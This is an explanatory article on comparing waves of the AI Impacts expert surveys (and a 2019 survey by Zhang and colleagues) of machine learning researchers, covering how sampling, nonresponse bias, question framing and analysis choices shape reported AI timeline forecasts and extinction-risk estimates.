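# Comparing surveys of machine learning researchers on catastrophic AI risk over time

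## The surveys, and what a difference between two of them can mean

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is a questionnaire that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, sends to people who have recently published machine learning research. Much of it is about when machines will be able to fold laundry, write a bestseller, or do every job. A smaller part is about how advanced AI will turn out for humanity. Katja Grace has led the survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and each round of a repeated survey is called a wave. In 2019, a different team, with Baobao Zhang as lead author, put similar questions to a similar group. This was a separate survey, though it could be mistaken for a wave of the first because Zhang had also worked on the 2016 survey.

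The questions about outcomes depend on the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* (ESPAI is the survey's acronym) says HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents should ignore jobs where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and consider what machines could do, whether or not anyone would adopt them. This is a high bar, because machines that outperformed every surgeon and programmer but not plumbers would fall short of it.

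The question about long-run impact asks respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as an example of the last. A respondent who gives 5% to the last outcome is estimating its probability if HLMI arrives, over a long run with no end date, rather than the overall chance of an AI catastrophe. That 5% also covers extremely bad outcomes other than extinction. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) described the result more loosely, as a one in twenty chance that AI turns out extremely bad.

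*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that the median answer for "extremely bad" was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. Other figures from the same question changed. The mean for "extremely bad" rose from 9% in 2016 to 14% in 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), and was back at 9% in 2023. The share of respondents who gave that outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. The median for "extremely good" fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and was still 10% in 2023.

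The steady median of 5% is weaker evidence of steady opinion than it looks, because people answer in round numbers and the median can stay the same while answers change. In 2023, about 42% of respondents gave an answer below 5%, and 38% answered 10% or more. The median fell among the remaining fifth. In 2022, 48% answered 10% or more, and another three respondents in a hundred doing so would have been enough to double the median from 5% to 10%.

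Grace and colleagues sometimes read these numbers as a record of whether researchers have changed their minds. Comparing 2016 with 2022, they write that "researchers seem to have become somewhat less optimistic". In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace says the team can report changes over time because it has asked researchers "almost entirely identical questions" every time, apart from some new questions and small edits to keep task descriptions accurate. Few surveys of AI researchers have this strength, but keeping the questions consistent addresses only one of the ways in which two waves can differ.

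### Who was invited, and who answered

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. Every survey up to 2022 took its names from two of the leading ones, NeurIPS (NIPS until 2018) and ICML. In 2023 AI Impacts added three more conferences, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and a journal, JMLR. The 2016 row below comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). The 2019 row draws on two papers by the other team, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) and *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022). The 2023 counts come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The 2024 wave is missing because Grace's FAQ still lists its results as forthcoming.

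| Survey | Team | Dates | Authors published at | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | AI Impacts and collaborators | 3 May to 28 June 2016 | NIPS and ICML in 2015 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% | A financial reward, amount not stated |
| 2019 | **Another team** (Zhang and colleagues) | 16 September to 13 October 2019 | NeurIPS and ICML in 2018 | 2,652 or 3,030 | 524 | 20% or 17% | Lottery: a $250 gift card for one respondent in ten |
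| 2022 | AI Impacts | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML in 2021 (a random half) | About 4,271 | 738 | 17% | Not stated |
| 2023 | AI Impacts | 5 to 24 October 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and JMLR in 2022 | 18,459 working addresses | 2,778 | 15% | $50 |

The response rate is the share of people invited who answered at least part of the survey. For the 2019 survey, the rate differs between two papers because they count invitations differently, though both report 524 responses. The larger count includes people who had already answered in 2016, while the smaller covers only authors from the 2018 conferences. The 2019 team also sent out a corrected survey in March 2020 because a technical error had dropped some questions for part of the sample.

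A survey's sampling frame is the list of people from which the team draws its invitations, and every row of the table has a different one. AI Impacts collects a new set of author names for each wave, so a difference between two waves is a difference between two groups of people, though some individuals are in both. The 2022 frame held roughly 8,500 contactable people, and AI Impacts wrote to a random half of the authors because it was sharing the list with another survey. The 2016 frame, from the same two conferences, held 1,634. Even if every author from 2015 had still been publishing at those conferences in 2021, they would have made up less than a fifth of the 2022 frame.

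Some surveys have returned to earlier respondents. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues recontacted all 352 respondents from 2016. Eighty-four answered, and the team could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. This panel's date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, while the date from the fresh 2019 sample was only two years later than the 2016 date. With 49 people, the panel's shift could easily be due to chance, and the fresh sample had a less demanding definition of HLMI. Still, the two methods can give different results. AI Impacts also set up a matched panel in 2022, alongside its main survey. The figures people quote as a trend all come from fresh samples.

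### Five parts of a difference

Suppose one wave reports an average of 6% for some disaster and the next wave reports 9%. The three points between them can come from five places:

observed difference = change in belief + change in who is in the frame + change in nonresponse bias + change in how the question works + sampling error

Readers usually compare surveys to learn whether researchers' beliefs have changed. For example, forty researchers might put the risk of catastrophe at 6% in spring, see a startling new system come out in summer, and put the risk at 9% in autumn.

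A change in the frame can produce the same three points without anybody changing their mind. If theorists at one conference average 6% and roboticists at another average 12%, the average will rise from 6% to 9% when the first survey goes only to the theorists and the second goes to equal numbers of both. The frame changes most obviously when a survey adds venues, as AI Impacts did in 2023, but a conference that grows fivefold has changed its membership too. Whether that should count as noise depends on what one wants to know. If newcomers are more worried than established researchers, their arrival raises the average level of worry in the field even if no individual becomes more worried.

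Nonresponse bias is the error that results when people who answer a survey hold different views from those who don't. Suppose half the authors in a sampling frame put the risk at 0% and half put it at 12%, so the true average is 6%. In the first wave, both halves answer at the same rate and the survey average is 6%. In the second, the worried half answers three times as often as the other half, and the survey average is 9%.

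People tend to look at the response rate to judge this, and the rate in the table does fall, from 21% to 15%. The arithmetic shows why the fall itself matters little. If a share r of the frame answers, the true average is r × (average of those who answer) + (1 − r) × (average of those who don't). Subtract that from the average of those who answer, and the bias comes out as

bias = (1 − r) × (average of those who answer − average of those who don't)

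If the gap between researchers who reply and those who don't is 4 points, a response rate of 21% gives a bias of 3.2 points and a rate of 15% gives 3.4, so the drop in response adds about a quarter of a point. A change in the gap could move the bias a lot, but nobody can observe the gap directly. Research teams can look up the public records of people who did not reply. Grace and colleagues did this for 399 of them after the 2016 survey and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin. They added that they could not rule out bias from things they had not measured, which include what the people who did not reply think about AI.

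A survey's wording can also affect the answers. In an invented example, the same people, with the same beliefs, might answer 6% when a survey asks about "catastrophe" and 9% when it asks about "serious harm". Part of that gap would be legitimate, since serious harm covers more than catastrophe does. The rest would be a framing effect, a difference in answers that comes from how a question is worded rather than what it asks about. In real surveys, the two are often hard to separate.

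In 2016, 49% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, and in 2019, 68% did. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues note in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a conference summary of their ethics paper, that they had rewritten the definition of AI safety research for the 2019 survey, which might account for the rise. The 2019 results alone could not show whether it did. In 2022, AI Impacts asked again, with the type of definition it had used in 2016, and got 69%. New wording is therefore not needed to explain a rise of that size by 2022, although it may still have contributed to the 2019 result.

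Even identically worded questions may not be comparable across surveys. Earlier questions can affect how people answer later ones, and AI Impacts lists changes to "the order and flow of the questions" among the differences between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Respondents can also come to understand the same words differently. "Machine intelligence" may have meant something different to them in October 2023, nearly a year after ChatGPT's release, than in the summer of 2016.

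The last of the five is sampling error, which comes from chance in who responds. If the true average is 7.5% in both years, fifty respondents might average 6% in one year and a different fifty might average 9% in the other. Sampling error is the only one of the five with a standard formula. For a share p among n respondents, the standard error, or typical size of the error, is √(p(1 − p)/n). If 40% of 100 respondents give some answer, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two independent waves is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For two waves like this one, that is 6.9 points, so a ten-point gap between them would not be unusual.

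The n in the formula should be the number of people who answered the particular question, because AI Impacts gives many questions only to a random subset of respondents. In the 2016 wave, 167 of the 352 respondents answered the question about priority for safety research. The formula also assumes a random sample, but in 2016 and 2023 the team wrote to every author whose address it could find instead of drawing a sample. Chance still affects who responds, since someone who answers an email on Tuesday might have ignored it on Friday, and the formula accounts only for this kind of chance. Although a larger sample reduces sampling error, it does not reduce nonresponse bias.

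For averages, the five parts add up to the observed difference. For medians, and for shares above a cut-off such as 10%, one can still change the belief first, then the frame, then the rest, and get steps that total the observed difference. However, the size of each step can depend on the order of the changes.

### Why a steady bias drops out

Write each wave's figure as the truth plus a bias. Subtract the first wave from the second:

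difference = (second truth − first truth) + (second bias − first bias)

If the two biases are equal, the last bracket is zero. Suppose the true average is 6% in both waves, and worried researchers are keener to answer, which raises the reported figure by 3 points each time. The survey reports 9% twice, which is too high but correctly shows no change. If the second wave instead pays well enough to bring in people who don't much care about the topic, and the bias falls to 1 point, the survey reports 9% and then 7%. The second figure is more accurate, but the survey now shows a 2-point drop even though the true average hasn't changed.

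If critics show that worried people are overrepresented in the surveys, that weakens the estimates of how concerned researchers are, but it may not affect the trend. Evidence that a newer wave has better methods supports that wave's estimate, but it is also a reason to distrust the trend.

The bias can also change even if people's response habits stay the same. In the earlier example, everyone in the frame puts the risk at either 0% or 12%, and the worried answer three times as often. If the worried share of the frame grows from half to four fifths, the bias falls from 3 points to about 1.5. The true average rises by 3.6 points, but the survey shows a rise of only 2.1.

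The same reasoning applies when two surveys give the same result. In the FAQ, Grace addresses the worry that people respond because they recognise the survey's authors or their links to AI safety. Grace replies that those names were much less known in 2016, yet the median for "extremely bad" was 5% then, as it was in 2023. This is evidence against a large effect of fame. But an observed difference of zero means only that the five parts sum to zero. A growing bias could have offset a fall in belief, and this median changes slowly anyway.

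In a split-sample test, a team gives one wording to a randomly chosen half of its respondents and another wording to the other half, in the same weeks. Beliefs, sampling frame and nonresponse then differ between the halves only by chance, so any difference too large to be sampling error must come from the wording. AI Impacts has built several of these tests into every wave of its survey.

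## Tasks or occupations, years or probabilities: framing effects in the timing questions

AI Impacts' best documented split-sample tests concern timing. Wording also affects answers to the disaster questions, but it produces larger gaps in the timing questions in all three published waves. The team has also released enough numbers to work out how framing affects trends in the timing answers.

### Every task or every occupation

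Respondents are randomly assigned a question about human-level AI. Most get the one about HLMI, which covers every task. Others get one about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions make an exception for work where being human is an advantage, and both focus on feasibility rather than adoption. The table shows the combined forecasts that Grace and colleagues report.

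| Wave | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 10% chance of FAOL | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap between 50% dates | Answers (HLMI, FAOL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 | 77 years | 259, 97 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 | 104 years | 461, 202 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 | 69 years | 1,714, 774 |

The 2016 counts include answers that data cleaning would remove. The journal article also gives two dates for FAOL from the 2016 survey, 2138 in a table and 2136 in the text. Rounding probably explains the difference, since the original paper on that survey gives 122 years in its body and 120 in its abstract.

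Respondents as a group put full automation of labor (FAOL) at least 69 years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). It is hard to see how this gap could be real, because an occupation looks like a bundle of tasks. If machines can do everything a surgeon does better and more cheaply, no part of surgery still needs a human. FAOL should therefore arrive with HLMI or before it, since some tasks belong to no occupation. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they don't know the cause. In their 2024 preprint they add that the relationship between tasks and occupations is debatable, so someone might consistently believe that a job is more than the sum of its tasks.

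The HLMI and FAOL questions also differ in their instructions and in the questions that come before them. In the 2022 questionnaire (AI Impacts, 2022), both versions of the HLMI question follow an instruction to assume that science "continues without major negative disruption", but the FAOL question lacks it. Before dating FAOL, respondents estimate when machines will be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then name an occupation they expect to be among the last to be automated, and date that as well. In 2023 the most common choices were in computing and mathematics (91 answers), the sciences (77) and health care (56). Having dated a hard case, respondents can't consistently give an earlier date for FAOL. These earlier questions could therefore push the FAOL date back, which would be a context effect.

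Random assignment shows that the definition, instruction and earlier questions together change the answers. It can't show which of them causes the change, but some of the other figures narrow down the possibilities.

The FAOL question lacks the HLMI question's instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. This difference may account for some of the gap between the two forecasts, but it is a poor explanation for all of it. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reran the 2023 analysis and gives more points on the two curves. By 2051 the HLMI forecast has passed 50%, while the FAOL forecast is at 20%. By 2110 they are at 80% and 50%. If these averages were one person's beliefs and the instruction explained the whole gap, that person would have to put the probability of a disruption that stops automation from arriving on time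 at about 60% by 2051, but only about 38% by 2110. Since the chance that a disruption has happened can't fall over time, the person would have to think that a disruption is likely within three decades and that science would often recover and catch up.

The forecasts for single occupations are evidence against another simple explanation, that "all occupations" just sounds like a lot. In 2023 the combined 50% dates for surgeons and for AI researchers were both later than the date for HLMI, even though a machine that can do every task can also do surgery. Solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was forecast to take 27 years, compared with 24 for HLMI. That last difference could be chance, since each task got around 250 answers. Still, the late dates appear as soon as people are asked about concrete examples, which fits the idea that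 they grow more cautious when they think through a particular job. After the 2016 wave, AI Impacts reported that asking about specific jobs "massively changes HLMI forecasts".

The preprint also suggests, based on the team's experience testing questions, that people may picture physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Or they may take FAOL to mean employers have actually replaced their workers, despite the instruction to the contrary.

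The survey also provides a third, cruder estimate. Respondents report how long they have worked in their subfield and how much of the distance to human-level performance it has covered in that time. Extending those rates gave a median of 19 years in 2023, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This is some evidence that the HLMI date is closer to what researchers believe, although a subfield reaching human level is a much smaller event than machines doing everything.

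The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, goes further and argues that the two dates can't both make sense. On this view, readers should take 2047 as roughly what researchers think and use 2116 only for comparison with answers to similarly worded questions in other waves. A distortion that stays the same from wave to wave would not affect that comparison.

### Naming a year or naming a probability

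The second test applies to every question about when a milestone will arrive. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents say how many years it will take until HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. In the fixed-years framing, they give the probability that it will exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. The team assigns half of the sample to each framing, and each person keeps the same one throughout the survey.

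Both framings ask for three points on the same curve of how the probability of HLMI rises over time. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years should write "20 years" in one version and "50%" in the other. In their paper on the 2016 wave, Grace and colleagues call the framings logically equivalent, apart from the different points they sample, but report that respondents don't treat them that way.

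The raw 2023 answers, tabulated by Adamczewski, differ widely between the two framings. Respondents asked for a number of years gave a median of 20 years for a 50% chance of HLMI. Among those asked for probabilities, the median was 30% for 20 years from now and reached 50% only at 40 years. FAOL shows the same pattern. Respondents asked for years gave medians of 40 years for a 10% chance and 70 years for a 50% chance, while those asked for probabilities gave a median of just 10% for 50 years from now.

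To get a single date, the team fits a smooth curve to each person's three points, averages the probabilities for each future year, and finds where the average crosses 50%. In the 2023 survey, that date was 17 years away with fixed probabilities and 34 years away with fixed years. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) gives 29 and 46 years for the previous survey.

Nobody knows which framing is more accurate. The 2016 paper notes that earlier forecasting research found the same kind of difference but did not settle the question. The team gives the two framings equal weight, so the 2047 forecast for HLMI combines two answers that are 17 years apart.

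### What a framing effect does to a trend

For a trend, the compromise matters less than whether it stays the same. Let P be the number of years from the fixed-probabilities half, Y the number from the fixed-years half, and w the weight on P. As an approximation,

combined forecast = w × P + (1 − w) × Y

and the change from wave 1 to wave 2 is

w₁ × (P₂ − P₁) + (1 − w₁) × (Y₂ − Y₁) + (w₂ − w₁) × (P₂ − Y₂)

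The last term is the effect of changing the mix of framings between waves. It is zero if both waves split respondents evenly between the two framings, however much the answers differ by framing.

| Wave | Fixed probabilities | Fixed years | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 29 years | 46 years | 37 years |
| 2023 | 17 years | 34 years | 24 years |
| Change | −12 | −12 | −13 |

The HLMI forecast fell by 12 years under both the fixed-probabilities and fixed-years framings. The combined forecast fell by 13, mainly because the team averages probabilities rather than dates, and slightly because of rounding. The proportion of answers from each framing stayed very nearly constant. In 2023 the team had 875 usable HLMI answers with fixed probabilities and 837 with fixed years, an imbalance that could move the combined forecast by about 0.2 years.

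If AI Impacts had dropped the fixed-years framing in 2022 to shorten the survey, the same respondents, with the same beliefs, would have produced a forecast of 29 years instead of 37. In a comparison with 2016, HLMI would have appeared to move eight years closer only because half the survey was missing. If the team had instead dropped that framing in 2023, the forecast would have fallen by 20 years, from 37 to 17, and seven of those years would have come from the change in method. If it had kept only the fixed-years framing in 2023, the forecast would have fallen by three years. Grace and colleagues cite this last comparison as a sign of how far opinion had moved, because even the framing that tends to produce later forecasts gave a shorter one in 2023 than the two framings combined had in 2022.

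Grace had the same problem when comparing the 2016 wave with older surveys by other teams. Those surveys had asked only for years, and their median dates for something like HLMI ranged from 2035 to 2050. In AI Impacts' *some survey results*, a blog post about the 2016 data, Grace therefore used the median answer from the fixed-probabilities half, 2057, instead of the combined 2061. This matched the framing, though the older surveys still defined HLMI differently from the 2016 wave.

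The team also tested the shift between 2022 and 2023 within a single framing. Among people who named years, the average answer for a 50% chance of HLMI fell by 12.5 years (95% interval 7.6 to 17.4), and for FAOL it fell by 37.5 years (95% interval 13 to 62). These averages are trimmed means, which leave out the most extreme answers at each end. Some trimming is necessary because a few people answer "never". In 2023 the team recorded "never" as 100 million years, and the ordinary mean for a 50% chance of FAOL came to about 784,000 years. In 2022 it had recorded "never" as the highest number anyone else gave, so untrimmed means from the two surveys would not be comparable.

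The question asks for a number of years from now, so a little over one of the 12.5 years is the time that passed between the waves. The rest is too large to be sampling error and can't come from the mix of framings. The added conferences are also an unlikely cause, because in 2023 authors from the two original conferences and authors from the new venues differed by only a quarter of a year on HLMI, and by about six years on FAOL. The most natural explanation for most of the drop is that researchers changed their minds, although changes in question order and in who chose to answer could have contributed.

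But keeping the mix of framings constant cancels the framing effect only if the effect is also constant. If the fixed-years framing added 17 years in one wave and 10 in the next, the combined forecast would fall by about three and a half years without any change in belief. The effect looks stable in years, at 17 in both 2022 and 2023, but it grew as a proportion: the fixed-probabilities forecast was 63% of the fixed-years forecast in 2022 and 50% in 2023. For 2016, a regression on individual answers gives a ratio of about 71%, with a 95% interval of roughly 51% to 99%. If the ratio had stayed at 63% in 2023, with the fixed-probabilities forecast still at 17 years, the fixed-years forecast would have been 27 years rather than 34, and the combined forecast about three and a half years sooner. This uncertainty is too small to account for a 13-year shift, and holding the ratio at 63% would make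 the shift larger.

The gap between HLMI and FAOL has been less steady, and the choice of wording can reverse a trend. From 2016 to 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier while the FAOL date moved 26 years later. A survey that asked only about occupations would have found that researchers expected human-level AI later than before. Some of this may be noise, because only 97 people answered the FAOL question in 2016 and 202 in 2022. The FAOL curve is also very flat. In Adamczewski's rerun of the 2023 data, the HLMI forecast takes 16 years to climb from 20% to 50% and the FAOL forecast takes 59, so the same change in probability moves the FAOL date almost four times as far. Between 2022 and 2023, the FAOL date moved 48 years earlier and the HLMI date 13 years earlier, but this need not mean that researchers changed their minds more about FAOL.

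Even when the question wording stays the same, the apparent trend depends on which figure is reported. In 2022 AI Impacts described the HLMI timeline as about eight years shorter than in 2016 because the forecast wait had fallen from 45 years to 37, but the forecast date had moved only from 2061 to 2059. After the team made slight changes to its code and data cleaning, the 2059 date became 2060. Between 2016 and 2023, the 50% dates for both milestones moved earlier, while the 10% dates moved later.

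### How much the analysis moves the dates

Tom Adamczewski's 2024 reanalysis, which AI Impacts published, applies different methods to the same 2023 answers. It treats HLMI and FAOL as two framings of one question and pools them with equal weight. For each year, it uses the median respondent's probability instead of the mean. It replaces the team's gamma curves, which have two adjustable parameters and so can't always pass through three points, with curves that can. It also shows how much respondents disagree by displaying the range covered by the middle half of them.

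| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Pooled, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The FAOL date in the rerun is six years earlier than the published 2116.

The new curves make little difference. Some of the old ones fit badly, and one gave 99.98% for 150 years from now when the respondent had said 90%, but such errors mostly cancel out in the average. Switching from mean to median changes the shape of the forecast. The median starts lower and finishes higher, which moves the 20% date later and the 80% date earlier. For example, if three respondents give probabilities of 0%, 5% and 85% for an early date, the mean is 30% and the median is 5%. If they give 20%, 95% and 98% for a much later date, the mean is 71% and the median is 95%. Near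 the middle, the two methods roughly agree. Adamczewski notes that when HLMI and FAOL are kept apart, the new method gives 50% dates very similar to the old method's, so the 2073 date comes almost entirely from pooling them.

Other ways of averaging could make more difference. The mean of 1% and 10% is 5.5%. If the first respondent becomes ten times more doubtful and answers 0.1%, the mean falls only to 5.05%, while an average based on odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. Adamczewski could not use an odds-based average because many respondents give answers at or near 0% or 100% for any given year, and a single 0% makes the whole average 0%. In the FAOL answers for 2080 and 2100, respondents cluster near 0% and near 100%, so the 50% date depends mostly on the size of each cluster.

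Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is an improvement and moderate confidence in pooling the HLMI and FAOL answers. One reason for pooling is practical: people tend to repeat a single number, and the current practice lets them choose which one. Of seven papers Adamczewski found that cited either date from the 2023 survey, six gave only HLMI and one gave both. Pooling would also be consistent with how the original team already merges the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities halves, despite the gap between them. But those halves share a definition of the event, while HLMI and FAOL do not. If a person can sensibly expect one decades before the other, the pooled date of 2073 does not correspond to a specific event.

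A LessWrong post relayed the reanalysis under the title *experts ai timelines are longer than you have been told*. The pooled date of 2073 is 26 years later than the widely quoted 2047, but it comes from the same experts and the same answers. The published HLMI date for 2022 was 2060, so replacing 2047 with 2073 would turn a shift of 13 years earlier into one of 13 years later. According to Adamczewski, AI Impacts plans to use the new code for future waves, so anyone comparing those results with earlier ones will first need to rerun the old answers with the same settings.

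## How the disaster question is worded

AI Impacts combines the answers from the two formats of its timing questions into a single date, but it reports the answers to its four disaster questions separately. Anyone who quotes a single figure for the risk is therefore choosing a particular wording, whether or not they realize it.

Every respondent gets the long-run impact question, the only one of the four that has been asked since 2016. Its five outcomes run from "extremely good", such as a future in which people quickly come to flourish far more than now, to "extremely bad". The middle one is "more or less neutral", with "on balance good" and "on balance bad" on either side of it.

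At the end of the survey, each respondent also gets one of three extinction questions, assigned at random. All three begin "What probability do you put on" and then name a cause and the same outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The cause is "future AI advances" in the general version and "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" in the loss-of-control version. The hundred-year version, new in 2023, adds "within the next 100 years" to the general one.

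| Question | Outcome | Cause | Time limit | Assumes HLMI? | Must add to 100%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run impact | "Extremely bad", such as extinction | HLMI | None | Yes | Yes, across five outcomes |
| General extinction | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Future AI advances | None | No | No |
| Loss of control | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Human inability to control advanced AI | None | No | No |
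| Hundred-year | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Future AI advances | 100 years | No | No |

The next table gives the 2023 results that Grace and colleagues report, with the means for the extinction questions from their preprint.

| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run impact | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| General extinction | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
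| Loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Hundred-year | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

At one point the paper describes the shares for the extinction questions as answers "greater than" 10%, but its chart gives the same figures for answers of 10% or higher. The chart must be right, because the median answer on loss of control is exactly 10%, and it would be higher if 51% of people had answered above 10%.

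### Mixing the wordings

Grace and colleagues call the answers to the extinction questions mostly consistent. The medians support that, but the means differ much more. The mean for the general extinction question is 7 points higher than the mean for the long-run question. Both questions were asked in the same three weeks of October 2023, and everyone who answered the general question had already answered the long-run one.

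The mean answer to the long-run question fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, a smaller difference than the gap between the long-run and general extinction questions in 2023. Comparing answers across wordings can therefore suggest a rise or a fall. Going from the long-run question in 2022 to the general question in 2023 (16%) gives a rise of 2 points, while going from the general question in 2022 (about 16%) to the long-run question in 2023 gives a fall of 7. The mean for the general question alone rose by half a point. The share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance is just as easy to misread. It was 48% on the long-run question in 2022 and ranged from 38% to 51% in 2023, depending on the question.

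The long-run question should get higher answers than the general extinction question, because "extremely bad" covers extinction and other terrible outcomes, and because the question assumes that HLMI arrives. Instead, its average is 7 points lower, at 9% compared with 16%. Suppose one person believed both averages and thought HLMI had a 90% chance of ever arriving. HLMI would then contribute 0.9 × 9%, or about 8 points, to the total risk. To reach 16%, the other 8 points would have to come from the 10% of futures without HLMI, and AI would have to ruin humanity in about four fifths of those.

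A respondent could give both answers without contradiction if they thought disempowerment need not be bad. If machines ran the world permanently and treated people well, that might count as permanent disempowerment in one question and "on balance good" in the other. This seems unlikely to account for all 7 points.

The answer format is a more ordinary explanation. A respondent with no firm view might start from about 20% per box and adjust when there are five boxes to fill, but start from 50% when there is a single blank for the probability of extinction. If one respondent in ten writes 50% instead of 5%, the mean rises by 4.5 percentage points, while the median may not move. Question order could also matter, because respondents reach the extinction question only after the rest of the survey.

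The gap between the two means has varied, and it was less than 2 points in 2022, so a reader can't convert one question's results into the other's by adding a fixed amount.

### The loss-of-control puzzle

In both waves, answers to the general question were lower than answers to the loss-of-control question, though they should have been at least as high. The general question covers any human extinction caused by AI advances, which includes extinction because humans can't control advanced AI. It also covers other cases, such as a terrorist group using an obedient AI system to design a virus.

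Chance is the first thing to rule out. The standard error of a mean is the standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the answers are) divided by the square root of the number of answers. Grace and colleagues' preprint gives the figures needed to calculate it.

| Wave | General: mean (standard deviation), answers | Loss of control: mean (standard deviation), answers | Gap | Standard error of the gap |
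|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 15.7% (22.1), 149 | 20.5% (26.2), 162 | 4.8 points | 2.7 points |
| 2023 | 16.2% (23), 1,321 | 19.4% (26), 661 | 3.2 points | 1.2 points |

The 2022 gap is 1.8 standard errors. If the wording made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in twelve, so the 2022 gap alone is weak evidence that wording matters. The 2023 gap is 2.7 standard errors, which chance would produce less than one time in a hundred. Pooling the two waves, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a gap of about 3.5 points, or 3.2 standard errors, which chance would produce roughly one time in 600.

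The medians make the difference look bigger than it is. In 2023 the median answer was 5% for the general version and 10% for the loss-of-control version, but the share of people who answered 10% or more was 47% for the first and 51% for the second. The medians fall on different round numbers because one share is just under half and the other is just over. The 4-point difference between the shares is only about 1.7 standard errors.

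The team assigned the versions at random, which makes this a split-sample test. It is an unusually clean one because consistent beliefs can't produce a gap in this direction, so the gap must come from either chance or how people read the question.

Naming a cause could raise respondents' estimates, because people often judge a detailed story more likely than a vaguer one that includes it, a mistake known as the conjunction fallacy. Tone may matter too, since "advances" sounds more pleasant than "inability to control." "Future advanced AI systems" also implies that such systems will exist, while "future AI advances" could mean modest improvements to chatbots.

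Alternatively, some respondents may read the loss-of-control question as conditional, assuming that humans have failed to control advanced AI and estimating how likely this is to end in extinction. They would give higher answers without contradicting themselves, because they would be answering a different question. AI Impacts could separate some of these explanations with another version that named "future advanced AI systems" as the cause but didn't mention control.

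The wording effect is probably larger than 3 points, because the loss-of-control answers should have been lower than the general ones. If respondents attribute, to take a hypothetical figure, a quarter of the risk to other causes such as misuse, a consistent average for loss of control would be about 12%, and the actual 19.4% would be 7 points too high. Respondents do take misuse seriously. In another part of the 2023 survey, 73% said that AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses deserved substantial or extreme concern. More people chose "extreme" for that scenario than for a powerful AI system with badly set goals causing a catastrophe.

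The hundred-year version gives more sensible results, since a time limit can only remove risk and its mean is 1.8 points below that of the general version. This difference is smaller than the one made by naming a cause, and at 1.7 standard errors it could be chance. The 6-point difference in the 10% share is 2.5 standard errors, which is harder to attribute to chance. Taken at face value, the means imply that almost nine tenths of all future risk from AI falls within the century ending in 2123.

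In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace uses this kind of nesting to argue that the median researcher sees at least a 5% risk. If people say 5% for the next hundred years, the chance over all time must be at least 5%, and if they say 5% for a specific cause, the chance from any cause must be at least 5%. The logic is fine, but it also implies that the median for the general question should be at least 10%, because the median for loss of control was 10%. When AI Impacts asked the general question directly, the median was 5%. The 5% floor holds only because Grace takes the lowest of the three medians.

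### What counts as disempowerment

All four questions cover more than extinction. Grace explains in the FAQ that the team added "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" because it also cared about futures that are effectively the end of humanity even though some people are still alive. For example, humans might survive on a reserve but permanently have no say in what happens to the planet.

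The threshold for disempowerment is less clear. Two scenarios in the 2023 survey's question about concerns are borderline. In one, near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless. In the other, people lose much of their say in decisions to powerful AI systems with bad goals. Respondents might disagree about whether these count as severe disempowerment of the species, and their percentages would then describe different events.

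Grace lists this among the survey's most serious limitations. The results do not show how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and Grace says some evidence suggests the fraction is low. Some respondents wrote about other risks in their comments, and in Grace's experience AI researchers often worry more about other things. Grace concedes that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can be misleading if many respondents had something else in mind, especially because people may think of different causes when they read the full and shortened wordings.

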